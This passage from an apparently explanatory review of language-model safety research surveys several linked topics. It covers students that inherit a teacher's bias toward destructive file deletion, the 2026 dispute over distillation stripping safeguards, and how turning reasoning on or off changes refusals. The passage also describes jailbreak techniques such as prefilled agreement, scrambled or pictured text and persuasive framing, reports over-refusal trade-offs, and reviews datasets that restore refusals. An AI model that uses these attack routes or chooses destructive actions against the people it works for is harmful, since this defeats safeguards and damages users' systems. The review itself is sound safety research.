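Part of this increase did not come from the teacher's bias. The teacher's plans were short and went straight to a single action, while the original model's plans were longer and had several steps. A student that learns to act at once will sometimes pick a destructive action. Dang and colleagues therefore trained a format-matched control student, whose teacher had seen the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They trained another student from a teacher fine-tuned on random harmless tasks. They also let the agents inspect files and accounts before acting, and ran each action in a simulated system.

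| Model | Destructive first choice, single plan | Destructive first choice, several turns | Runs ending in destruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Llama 8B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When the agents could investigate first, both controls made destructive first choices about as rarely as the original model. The biased teacher's student still made them at a rate 20 points higher than the format-matched control, which is the best evidence that the bias itself passed through the filtered data.

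The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced students whose first choice was destructive 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of the time. A language model then rechecked the 1,200 filtered plans and removed one for a deletion call that the word filter had missed. Retraining the third student without that plan raised its rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. A single example shouldn't matter that much, so the change mostly reflects how unstable the training was.

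It is also unclear what transmits the bias to the students. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so which tasks remained might itself have carried information. But with teachers of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data and the students still became more destructive. Despite the bias, the students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

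The results across model families are weaker. When the Llama 8B teacher trained a Qwen 7B student, the destructive rate averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three runs was far below that baseline, at 3.6%. The average rise of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2-point rise that the random-task teacher caused in Llama, and there was no matching control for Qwen. The rise in Qwen could therefore come from the format of the plans alone. In a separate test, a preference for a shell command transferred more strongly to Qwen, but the test covered only 20 tasks.

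Dang and colleagues gave their teachers the bias on purpose, and neither teachers nor students were reasoning models. Deleting files is also a different behaviour from answering harmful requests. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) comes closer to refusals, using a teacher with deliberately weakened safety. It concludes that the weakness can pass to students through harmless data, and advises particular care when the teacher and student share a base architecture. DeepSeek's R1 had a different pretrained base from its Qwen and Llama students, and the evidence for subliminal learning is weakest when the bases differ. The students' starting models and training data are a simpler explanation for their weak refusals.

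### The dispute over distilling closed models

In 2026, what a student model inherits from its teacher became an issue in a dispute between the United States and China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that models built this way "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to keep the protections that US companies build against uses such as bioweapons development.

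The White House went further in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a memo that distillation let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation of American models. The advisory's executive summary focuses on copied capabilities, lower costs and evasion of access rules, and doesn't mention lost safeguards.

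China rejected the accusations. Its embassy called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the commerce ministry called the US announcements groundless and described distillation as a neutral and common technique. It also said that some US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's statement didn't address whether the resulting models were less safe. In the US, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

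Anthropic's post gives no safety measurements that would show whether distillation removes safeguards, which is a separate question from whether distillation happened. R1's own safety results don't show this either. The September advisory says that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3, but most of the models it lists, including GPT-5, came out after the original R1.

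Zhang, Loye and colleagues made the most relevant measurements, and they also used closed models as teachers for DeepSeek's 7B student. Before training, the success rate of attacks on the student averaged 63.3% across plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Teacher and type of response | Average attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 63.3% | 0.8% |
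| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to refuse firmly | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short trace | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, short trace | 7.3% | 12.0% |

A student can therefore learn to refuse from a closed model if the student's developer collects suitable refusals, though the o1-mini results show that this can backfire. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected mainly targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. Such data would probably contain few refusals, so it's plausible that the students didn't learn Claude's. But a lack of refusals in a dataset isn't evidence that the developer deliberately removed them.

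The finished model's safety also depends on its developer's own work, separate from the closed teacher. A Chinese developer starts from its own pretrained model, which never had Claude's safety training, and can add safety training of its own, as DeepSeek did with R1's harmlessness reward. A student can't inherit Anthropic's request screening and account bans, because they aren't part of Claude.

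## Running a reasoning model without its reasoning

Hybrid models, which can run with thinking on or off, in most cases refuse harmful requests a little more often with thinking off. But OpenAI's gpt-oss models become easier to attack when someone forces their reasoning off.

Running a model without its reasoning can mean any of four things:

- The operator uses a setting that the developer trained the model for, as in Qwen3. Several research groups have compared the two settings on the same weights.
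- Someone cuts the trace short, or forces it to be empty, in a model whose developer trained it to reason before answering. Researchers have tried this on DeepSeek's R1 students, gpt-oss and others.
- Further training on answers without traces teaches the model to respond directly. This changes the weights, and the evidence about its effect on safety is indirect.
- A product hides the trace from the user. The model still reasons, so its answers stay the same.

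### Thinking on and off in the same model

Latif and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models harmful prompts with thinking on and with thinking off. Each model had the same weights, numerical precision and response limit in both settings. The table shows the share of final answers that the judge labelled unsafe.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
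| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The answers themselves were unsafe more often with thinking on at every size. The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models, but chance could explain it for the 8B model (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues also counted unsafe traces, the increase was 5.2 to 13.4 points and clearly significant at every size. The models finished at least 98% of their answers with thinking on, so missing answers can't have distorted the comparison much.

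The choice of model mattered more than whether thinking was on or off. The 0.6B model with thinking off gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as the 8B model with thinking on. Turning thinking off also gave little protection against the most effective of 20 rewordings, under which the Qwen3 models complied with 93% to 95% of requests with thinking off and 98% to 99% with it on.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on SORRY-Bench, including its reworded prompts but without adding any attack of their own.

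| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Most of the average increase in the unsafe rate with thinking on comes from the reasoning traces. Across the four models, the unsafe rate averaged 9.3% with thinking off. With thinking on, it averaged 10.8% for answers alone and 16.3% when traces were also counted. Li and colleagues state that reasoning multiplied Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate by 3.1, but that figure includes traces, and the factor for answers alone is 1.9. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was safer with thinking on by either measure.

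Newer models that also accept images show a larger gap. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B on difficult harmful requests that combine text and images. The models' final answers were unsafe 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points more often with thinking on than with it off.

These averages don't show that between 24.7% and 30.8% of the harmful inputs got a safe answer in one setting and an unsafe answer in the other. The unsafe answer usually came with thinking on, but about one input in twenty got an unsafe answer only with thinking off. Someone who has the weights can try both settings, and only 40.5% to 44.5% of the harmful inputs got a safe answer in both.

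The "off" setting may also leave some reasoning in place. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that released hybrid models with thinking off still write some of the reflective text they normally put in a trace. Comparisons that rely on this setting may therefore understate the effect of removing reasoning completely.

### Disguised requests and longer reasoning

Whether thinking affects refusal depends heavily on how the user phrases the request. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrid models harmful requests from AdvBench, first stated plainly and then disguised in three known ways. The table shows the share of requests the models refused.

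| Form of the request | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Scrambled text | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Persuasive framing | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Words drawn as pictures | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Both models refused nearly every plain request in either setting, so a test with only plain AdvBench requests would have found no problem. Thinking made the biggest difference when the text was scrambled. Better decoding probably explains part of this, but not all, because thinking also reduced refusals of the persuasive requests, which need no decoding.

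Wu and colleagues suggest that a long trace competes with the user's request for the model's attention, so the request has less influence by the time the model answers. Much of their evidence that deeper reasoning harms "alignment", however, comes from a measure that has nothing to do with refusals. Their alignment loss rate is the percentage of a model's accuracy on mathematics or logic problems that it loses when the researchers add irrelevant text or wrap the problem in a nested scenario:

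$$\mathrm{ALR}(L)=\frac{A(L)-A'(L)}{A(L)}$$

*A*(*L*) is the accuracy on the original problems when the model may reason for up to *L* tokens, and *A*′(*L*) is the accuracy on the altered ones. On competition mathematics in nested scenarios, Qwen3-14B's loss rate rose from 9.2% without reasoning to 33.1% with up to 4,096 tokens of it. But the model was still more accurate on the altered problems with reasoning (32.9%) than without it (28.8%). The loss rate rose because reasoning improved accuracy more on the original problems than on the altered ones.

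Their refusal results in the table compare thinking off with a single reasoning limit, so they don't show how refusals change with longer reasoning. In another test, Wu and colleagues prompted models to reason at length about disguised requests and report that refusals fell further as the reasoning got longer. In other experiments, refusals didn't decline steadily with length.

### Forcing the trace to be empty

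In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of the reasoning trace in the six models DeepSeek originally distilled from R1. They forced the trace to be empty, replaced it with a sentence stating that the question needed little thought, or made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The table shows the rate of unsafe responses to 310 StrongREJECT prompts.

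| R1 student | Normal trace | Empty trace | One-sentence trace | Extended trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5B | 80.8% | 4.8% | 28.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 63.6% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 57.8% |
| Llama 8B | 53.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 57.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 49.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 70B | 44.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.1% |

The empty trace almost eliminated unsafe responses. It also reduced the rate of unsafe responses to 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, from 33–51% to 1–11%. The one-sentence trace was less reliable on these prompts, and with it the 7B model still responded unsafely to 36% of them.

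Some of this improvement comes from the scoring, because the judge assessed the trace and answer together. In a separate breakdown of normal StrongREJECT responses from R1 and its students, 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, while 36.5% had an unsafe answer. Forcing an empty trace must therefore have made the answers much safer too. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the students on harmless requests with an empty trace, so some of the gain could be over-refusal.

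Extending the trace also made the students safer, though by less. Of the four conditions, the normal length was the least safe for every student on StrongREJECT, so safety did not simply fall as reasoning got longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model forced to continue sometimes reconsiders a harmful plan.

### Attacks that reasoning helps a model resist

The strongest attack in Li and colleagues' tests supplies the opening words of the model's response, phrased as if the model had already agreed to help. On AdvBench, the attack's success rate against gpt-oss-120b was 0% with reasoning on and 35.2% with reasoning forced off. Across the datasets and both gpt-oss models, reasoning lowered the success rate by 9.5 to 35.2 percentage points.

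With its reasoning removed but no attack applied, gpt-oss-120b still refused almost every harmful request in AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench, so the trace acted more like a second line of defence than the only one. In Li and colleagues' examples, models with thinking on corrected themselves partway through a trace that was heading towards a harmful answer. A model with thinking off has no trace in which to make that correction.

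Most of the other hybrid models also resisted this attack better with thinking on, including some that were slightly less safe with thinking on when nobody attacked them. Reasoning helped both gpt-oss models, GLM-4.5-Air and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B resist ordinary jailbreak prompts, but it made the Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu-7B more vulnerable to them.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar split with a different method. They collected 2,500 of the harder harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, sampled 32 responses to each with and without a trace, and compared the majority outcomes. Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse, but made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply.

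The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, while the other three models refused fewer of both. Reasoning mostly changed how readily the models refused, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

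### Direct answers and hidden traces

The most direct test of training on answers without traces would be to train a reasoning model only on its own final answers and compare its refusals before and after. The available evidence is less direct. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two R1 students on responses to the same 40,000 prompts, about 45% of them harmful. One version of the data had direct answers from GPT-3.5, and the other had traces and answers from DeepSeek's 70B student. The table shows how the fine-tuning changed the 7B student.

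| Training data | StrongREJECT, unsafe | WildJailbreak, unsafe | Programming test, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.6% | 50.4% | 39.3% |
| Direct answers | 4.8% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Traces and answers | 46.6% | 38.8% | 39.6% |

Training on direct answers improved safety much more than training on responses with reasoning traces, but it also did far more damage to programming performance. The 8B student showed the same pattern. The two sets of responses also came from different teachers, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaving out the traces made the model safer. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger safety gain to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. Both datasets contained safety examples, so the experiment didn't test how training on ordinary direct answers, such as a shop's customer-service replies, would affect refusals.

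Latif and colleagues compared two separate 7B releases built on the same pretrained base: Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons first. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base, 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think. On AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 9.8% and 15.3%. Both kinds of training taught the model to refuse most harmful requests. Instruct was somewhat safer, but its training also differed from Think's in other ways, so the reasoning trace may not explain the gap.

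Li and colleagues found a similar difference between the Instruct and Thinking versions of two newer Qwen models. The Thinking versions were less safe without an attack but resisted the strongest attack better. For Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, however, the Instruct version was safer throughout.

Existing results include separate safety scores for traces and answers, so measuring the effect of hiding the trace needs no new experiment. On StrongREJECT, 58.9% of responses from R1 and its students contained something unsafe in the trace or the answer. Hiding the trace would lower the share with visible unsafe content to 36.5%. On WildJailbreak, the share would fall only from 51.1% to 43.0%, because fewer unsafe traces ended in safe answers.

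### When a model settles on refusing

If a model decides whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, removing the reasoning trace should make little difference. Ri and colleagues looked for signs of such an early decision by training a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The classifier used the activation at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any substantial reasoning.

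Its balanced accuracy, which gives refused and answered prompts equal weight, was between 76% and 88% for the four models, compared with 50% for chance. A classifier that used only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal state. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt.

Good prediction doesn't mean that the trace has no effect. A forecaster who knows the two teams can often predict the winner of a football match, but the match still determines the result. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut traces short. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final answers after each cut and measured how much those answers disagreed:

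$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

Here *q* is the share of answers that refuse. *V* is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average *V* was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, whereas its expected value would be 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. If the split were the same everywhere, a *V* of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of answers went one way.

This shows that a model forced to answer early usually answers consistently. But *V* would also be low if all eight answers were refusals after 20% of the trace and all eight were compliant after 100%, so a low *V* alone doesn't show that the rest of the trace has no effect on the answer.

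Ri and colleagues fill part of this gap with a test of individual sentences. They used language models to label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. The leaning switched at least once in 15% to 34% of traces. They then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches looked like deliberation but had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

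Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the whole trace influences the answer. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four models: the 7B and 8B R1 students, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace, then scored the answers with StrongREJECT's judge. If one of a prompt's traces always led to refusal and another always led to full compliance, the answers to that prompt would vary a lot overall but not at all once the trace was fixed.

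Many prompts followed this pattern. Holding the reasoning trace fixed reduced the variation in all four models and nearly eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. This suggests that the models did not always decide before reasoning. If they had, it wouldn't have mattered which trace they wrote.

To find where in the trace the outcome was determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked 32 prompts per model for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. For the 8B R1 student, one sentence was often enough to determine the outcome. On a request about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average harm scores of 0.98 and 0.00. These sentences had almost the same effect on the 7B student, which DeepSeek distilled from the same data. In gpt-oss-20b,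 the outcome was determined gradually over the whole trace.

These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. The classifier covers a broad set of prompts, and a model will refuse or answer many of them almost regardless of what it writes in its trace. The sentence-by-sentence test covers only prompts that the model might either refuse or answer. A model can therefore be predictable on most requests and still depend on its trace for the rest.

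### A late drop in the refusal signal

Another experiment suggests that whether a model refuses is settled at the end of the trace. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise activations that accompany refusals and applied it to every token of the trace. In several models that often complied with harmful requests, including R1 students, this refusal score rose early and stayed high through most of the trace, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

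The high score in the middle of the trace may not reflect a tendency to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. Because harmful subjects and refusals always appeared together, the classifier could have learned to detect harmful subjects as well as refusals. A model that recognises harm throughout its trace but would comply anyway might then show the same high score. This would fit the early signal that Ri and colleagues found, because they trained their classifier on each model's actual outcomes on both harmful and harmless prompts.

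The drop in refusal score at the end of the trace is probably not just an artefact of the classifier. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the score, and disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the trace short also made the drop smaller and increased refusals in the 7B and 8B R1 students, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results.

The cliff is harder to reconcile with self-jailbreaking, in which a model's own reasoning leads it to help with a harmful request. Yong and Bach found that a model's sense of harm fell when it wrote an excuse, which can happen anywhere in the trace, whereas Yin and colleagues' refusal score stayed high until the end. The results may differ because Yong and Bach studied another model, s1.1-7B, with another measure. Averaging could also hide the effect of the excuses, because Yin and colleagues rescaled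 traces to the same length and averaged them, which would blur brief drops at different points but preserve a drop that always comes at the end.

The early signal and self-jailbreaking are easier to reconcile. Yong and Bach also found that s1.1-7B was already inclined to comply before its trace began. An excuse could then push an undecided model towards complying, or it could accompany an outcome that was already likely. Yong and Bach measured how excuses affect activations, while Ri and colleagues measured how changes in the text affect final answers. Sampling answers from s1.1-7B before and after each excuse would show how often the excuse changes whether the model complies.

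### Whether it matters how the model learned to refuse

Removing the reasoning makes some models less safe and others safer, which may be due to differences in their training. A model that learned to refuse by reasoning about safety should become less safe without its trace. If reasoning training instead eroded refusals that a model had learned earlier, removing the trace should bring some of them back.

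Forcing an empty trace cut the unsafe rate of DeepSeek's 70B student on StrongREJECT from 44.7% to 0.3%, but this isn't good evidence that old refusals came back. The result fits the erosion half of the hypothesis, because the 70B student started as a Llama chat model that refused many harmful requests. However, the 7B, 8B, 14B and 32B students also ended at 0.3%, and they started from pretrained bases with no safety training to recover. They may have learned direct refusals during distillation, or an empty trace might simply make the models give short, cautious answers. Either could also explain the 70B student's improvement.

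Reasoning models built from the Qwen2.5 chat models would make a better test. When Zhu and colleagues trained two of these chat models on reasoning data, the responses without a trace were rarely unsafe, but the models were not forced to skip the trace, so those responses may not be representative. Forcing s1.1-7B to answer without a trace would avoid this problem. If its early tendency to comply matters, its refusals should only partly return.

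The evidence is stronger that removing the trace reduces safety more when the model learned to refuse through reasoning. gpt-oss is the only family in these comparisons known to have been trained with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy. Li et al. and Ri et al. both found that reasoning made gpt-oss safer. gpt-oss-20b also settles on refusing gradually, which suggests that it uses more of its trace than the 8B R1 student does.

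The way a model learned to refuse is probably one factor among several. OpenAI didn't train gpt-oss to work without a trace, so forcing it to do so might make it behave worse in general. However, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning also lack a setting to turn reasoning off, and Ri and colleagues found that they refused more often without a trace. GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS-36B resisted jailbreaks better with thinking on, and it isn't publicly clear whether their developers taught them to reason about safety.

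An operator is unlikely to remove gpt-oss's reasoning by accident, because even its lowest supported setting produces a trace. The 35.2% attack success rate applies only when someone forces the reasoning off and uses a strong attack. It doesn't show whether the shorter traces at the low setting protect less than the longer ones at the high setting.

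## Keeping or restoring safety during reasoning training

Developers who want a reasoning model to still refuse harmful requests can mix safety examples into the reasoning training or add a safety stage afterwards. Both approaches can cut unsafe answers to plain harmful requests to a few percent, sometimes with very little data. It is harder to do this without damaging the model's reasoning or teaching it to refuse harmless requests.

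### Mixing safety examples into the training data

Yong and Bach tested whether safety examples could prevent the loss of refusals in s1.1-7B. They repeated its reasoning training from the same Qwen2.5 chat model but added 50 examples from STAR-1, a dataset of reasoning traces that apply AI companies' usage policies to a request. The resulting model, SAFE-s1.1-7B, refused more than 95% of harmful requests, whereas the original had complied with about 80% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The added examples didn't lower mathematics or science scores.

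The traces changed less than the answers did. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still wrote an excuse for helping before refusing. Its internal compliance score had fallen, which may explain why the excuses no longer had much effect. The two safety tests, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

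Olmo 3 is a larger example of a developer training for both reasoning and refusal. Latif and colleagues tested the final Instruct and Think models, as well as the 7B checkpoints from each earlier stage of post-training. The middle stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
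|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained base | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

If the final Instruct model stands in for the safety-trained model, the retained fraction for Think on SORRY-Bench is

$$\frac{39.0-7.6}{39.0-3.9}\approx 0.89.$$

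On AILuminate it is 0.79. "Retained" is a loose word here, because Think never went through Instruct's training; the two branches run in parallel, on different data. The fraction means that the reasoning branch achieved about 89% of the chat branch's safety improvement.

Latif and colleagues also tested five versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. The mathematics version's rate, 35.1%, was close to the base model's. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore did little to teach refusals, and most of Think's safety probably came from its supervised stage.

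### Datasets for repairing a finished reasoning model

Most published repairs fine-tune a finished reasoning model on examples of safe reasoning. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models on SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 reasoning traces and answers. To build it, they sampled five responses to each prompt from DeepSeek's 70B distilled R1 model, kept the prompt only if a safety classifier accepted all five, and picked one of the responses at random.

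This filter favours easy prompts. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *THINKSAFE* that a prompt survives with probability *p*<sup>5</sup> if each response is safe with probability *p*. A prompt that the teacher handles safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of surviving, but one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance. The student is therefore trained on few of the prompts that are hard to handle safely.

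STAR-1 is a much smaller dataset. A large teacher model wrote traces that reason about a safety policy, another model scored them, and the developers kept the best 1,000. According to Latif and colleagues, the developers reported that training on these traces raised the average share of safe responses from DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student from 45.4% to 93.3% across four tests.

*RealSafe-R1* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1's distilled students on 15,000 traces that R1 wrote under explicit instructions to refuse harmful requests. The paper reports better resistance to both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, with no loss of reasoning ability. It attributes the preserved reasoning to training data that stays close to what the models already produce. However, the experiments with o1-mini's responses showed that training on a teacher's safe answers doesn't always make the student safe.

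Lee and colleagues tested SafeChain, STAR-1 and their own method, ThinkSafe, on the same models with the same judge. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT prompts that got a harmful response.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% | 41.9% |
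| R1 student, Llama 8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% | 26.5% |

SafeChain made the R1 students modestly safer but both Qwen3 models much less safe. Qwen3-8B already refused most of these requests, and SafeChain may have taught it to discuss them at length instead.

STAR-1 worked very well on the Llama student but left the Qwen student far short of the safety that STAR-1's developers reported. Part of the reason could be that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and may change a model less than updating all of its weights would. In the Llama student, STAR-1 also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered average reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 64.5%.

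### Safety examples in the model's own words

ThinkSafe has the model write its own safety training data. Lee and colleagues put a short instruction in front of each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse it. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and a safety classifier discards unsafe responses. For harmless prompts, the model responds without the instruction. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the remaining responses with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

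They argue that this changes the model less than a teacher's data would. Let *p* be the model's own distribution of responses to a prompt, α the share of them that the classifier accepts, and *p*<sup>+</sup> the distribution of the accepted ones. For any distribution *r* of accepted training responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+}).$$

The first term is unavoidable when training only on safe responses. If the model responds safely a quarter of the time, this term is log 4, or about 1.39, whoever writes the data. The second term is zero only if the training responses match the model's own safe ones, so a teacher with a different style increases it. It is also above zero for ThinkSafe, because the instruction affects which safe responses the model writes. The formula describes the training data and doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reason better.

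The instruction was essential. When Lee and colleagues left it out and applied SafeChain's five-response filter to Qwen3-8B's own output, the filter mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well. Their combined score, where lower is better, averages the harmful-response rates on three tests and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts. It was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training without the instruction and 4.5% after training with it.

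ThinkSafe had little effect on reasoning. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%, and the 7B and 8B R1 students stayed within half a point of their original accuracy. Safety improved less in the R1 students than in the larger Qwen3 models. ThinkSafe relies on a model already having some safety knowledge, and the students' starting models had no safety training. Size may matter as well, since Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful responses to 33.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The safety gains could be somewhat inflated, because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmful-request tests.

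Lee and colleagues found that refusals without reasoning traces were worse training data for R1 students than refusals with them. When they removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless examples, the 7B student's combined score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% and the 8B student's from 19.1% to 33.7%. This contrasts with the effect of forcing an empty trace when R1 students run, which makes them much safer.

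### An evolution strategy with 30 prompts

Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B without giving it any example responses to copy. Their method, ESPG, uses an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. At each step they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had each copy respond to ten prompts, and scored the responses with Claude Opus. They then updated the weights:

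$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\hat g_t-\eta\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the current weights, η the step size, and *ĝ<sub>t</sub>* the average of the random changes, weighted by how well each copy scored. The last term pulls the weights back towards the original model, θ<sub>0</sub>, with a strength set by λ. For harmful prompts, three quarters of the score depended on the safety of the answer and one quarter on the trace. For harmless prompts, the score measured helpfulness, so refusing lowered it.

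ESPG's training set had only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, but the full run generated 90,000 responses, or about 3,000 per prompt. The method therefore needs few prompts but a lot of computing and judging. During training, the researchers also used a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, but they removed it for the tests.

On 200 new harmful prompts, the unsafe rate for complete responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. That is close to the 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, which Latif and colleagues give as VibeThinker's starting model. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the original weights, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, an improvement over the original small enough to be due to chance. With the reinforcement learning method they tried for comparison, the unsafe rate was 15.2%, although that run used different data and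 a different number of responses.

The improvement needs confirmation because it comes from one training run, the same Claude model scored both the training and the test responses, and the researchers had checked earlier versions on the same test prompts. They also didn't run a test such as XSTest to measure over-refusal.

### The safety tax and a partial remedy

Restoring safety by training only for refusal can seriously damage a model's reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. One version of the data used SafeChain's long traces. The other, called DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same short trace and a refusal. The reasoning score below is the average across competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science.

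| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 32B chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

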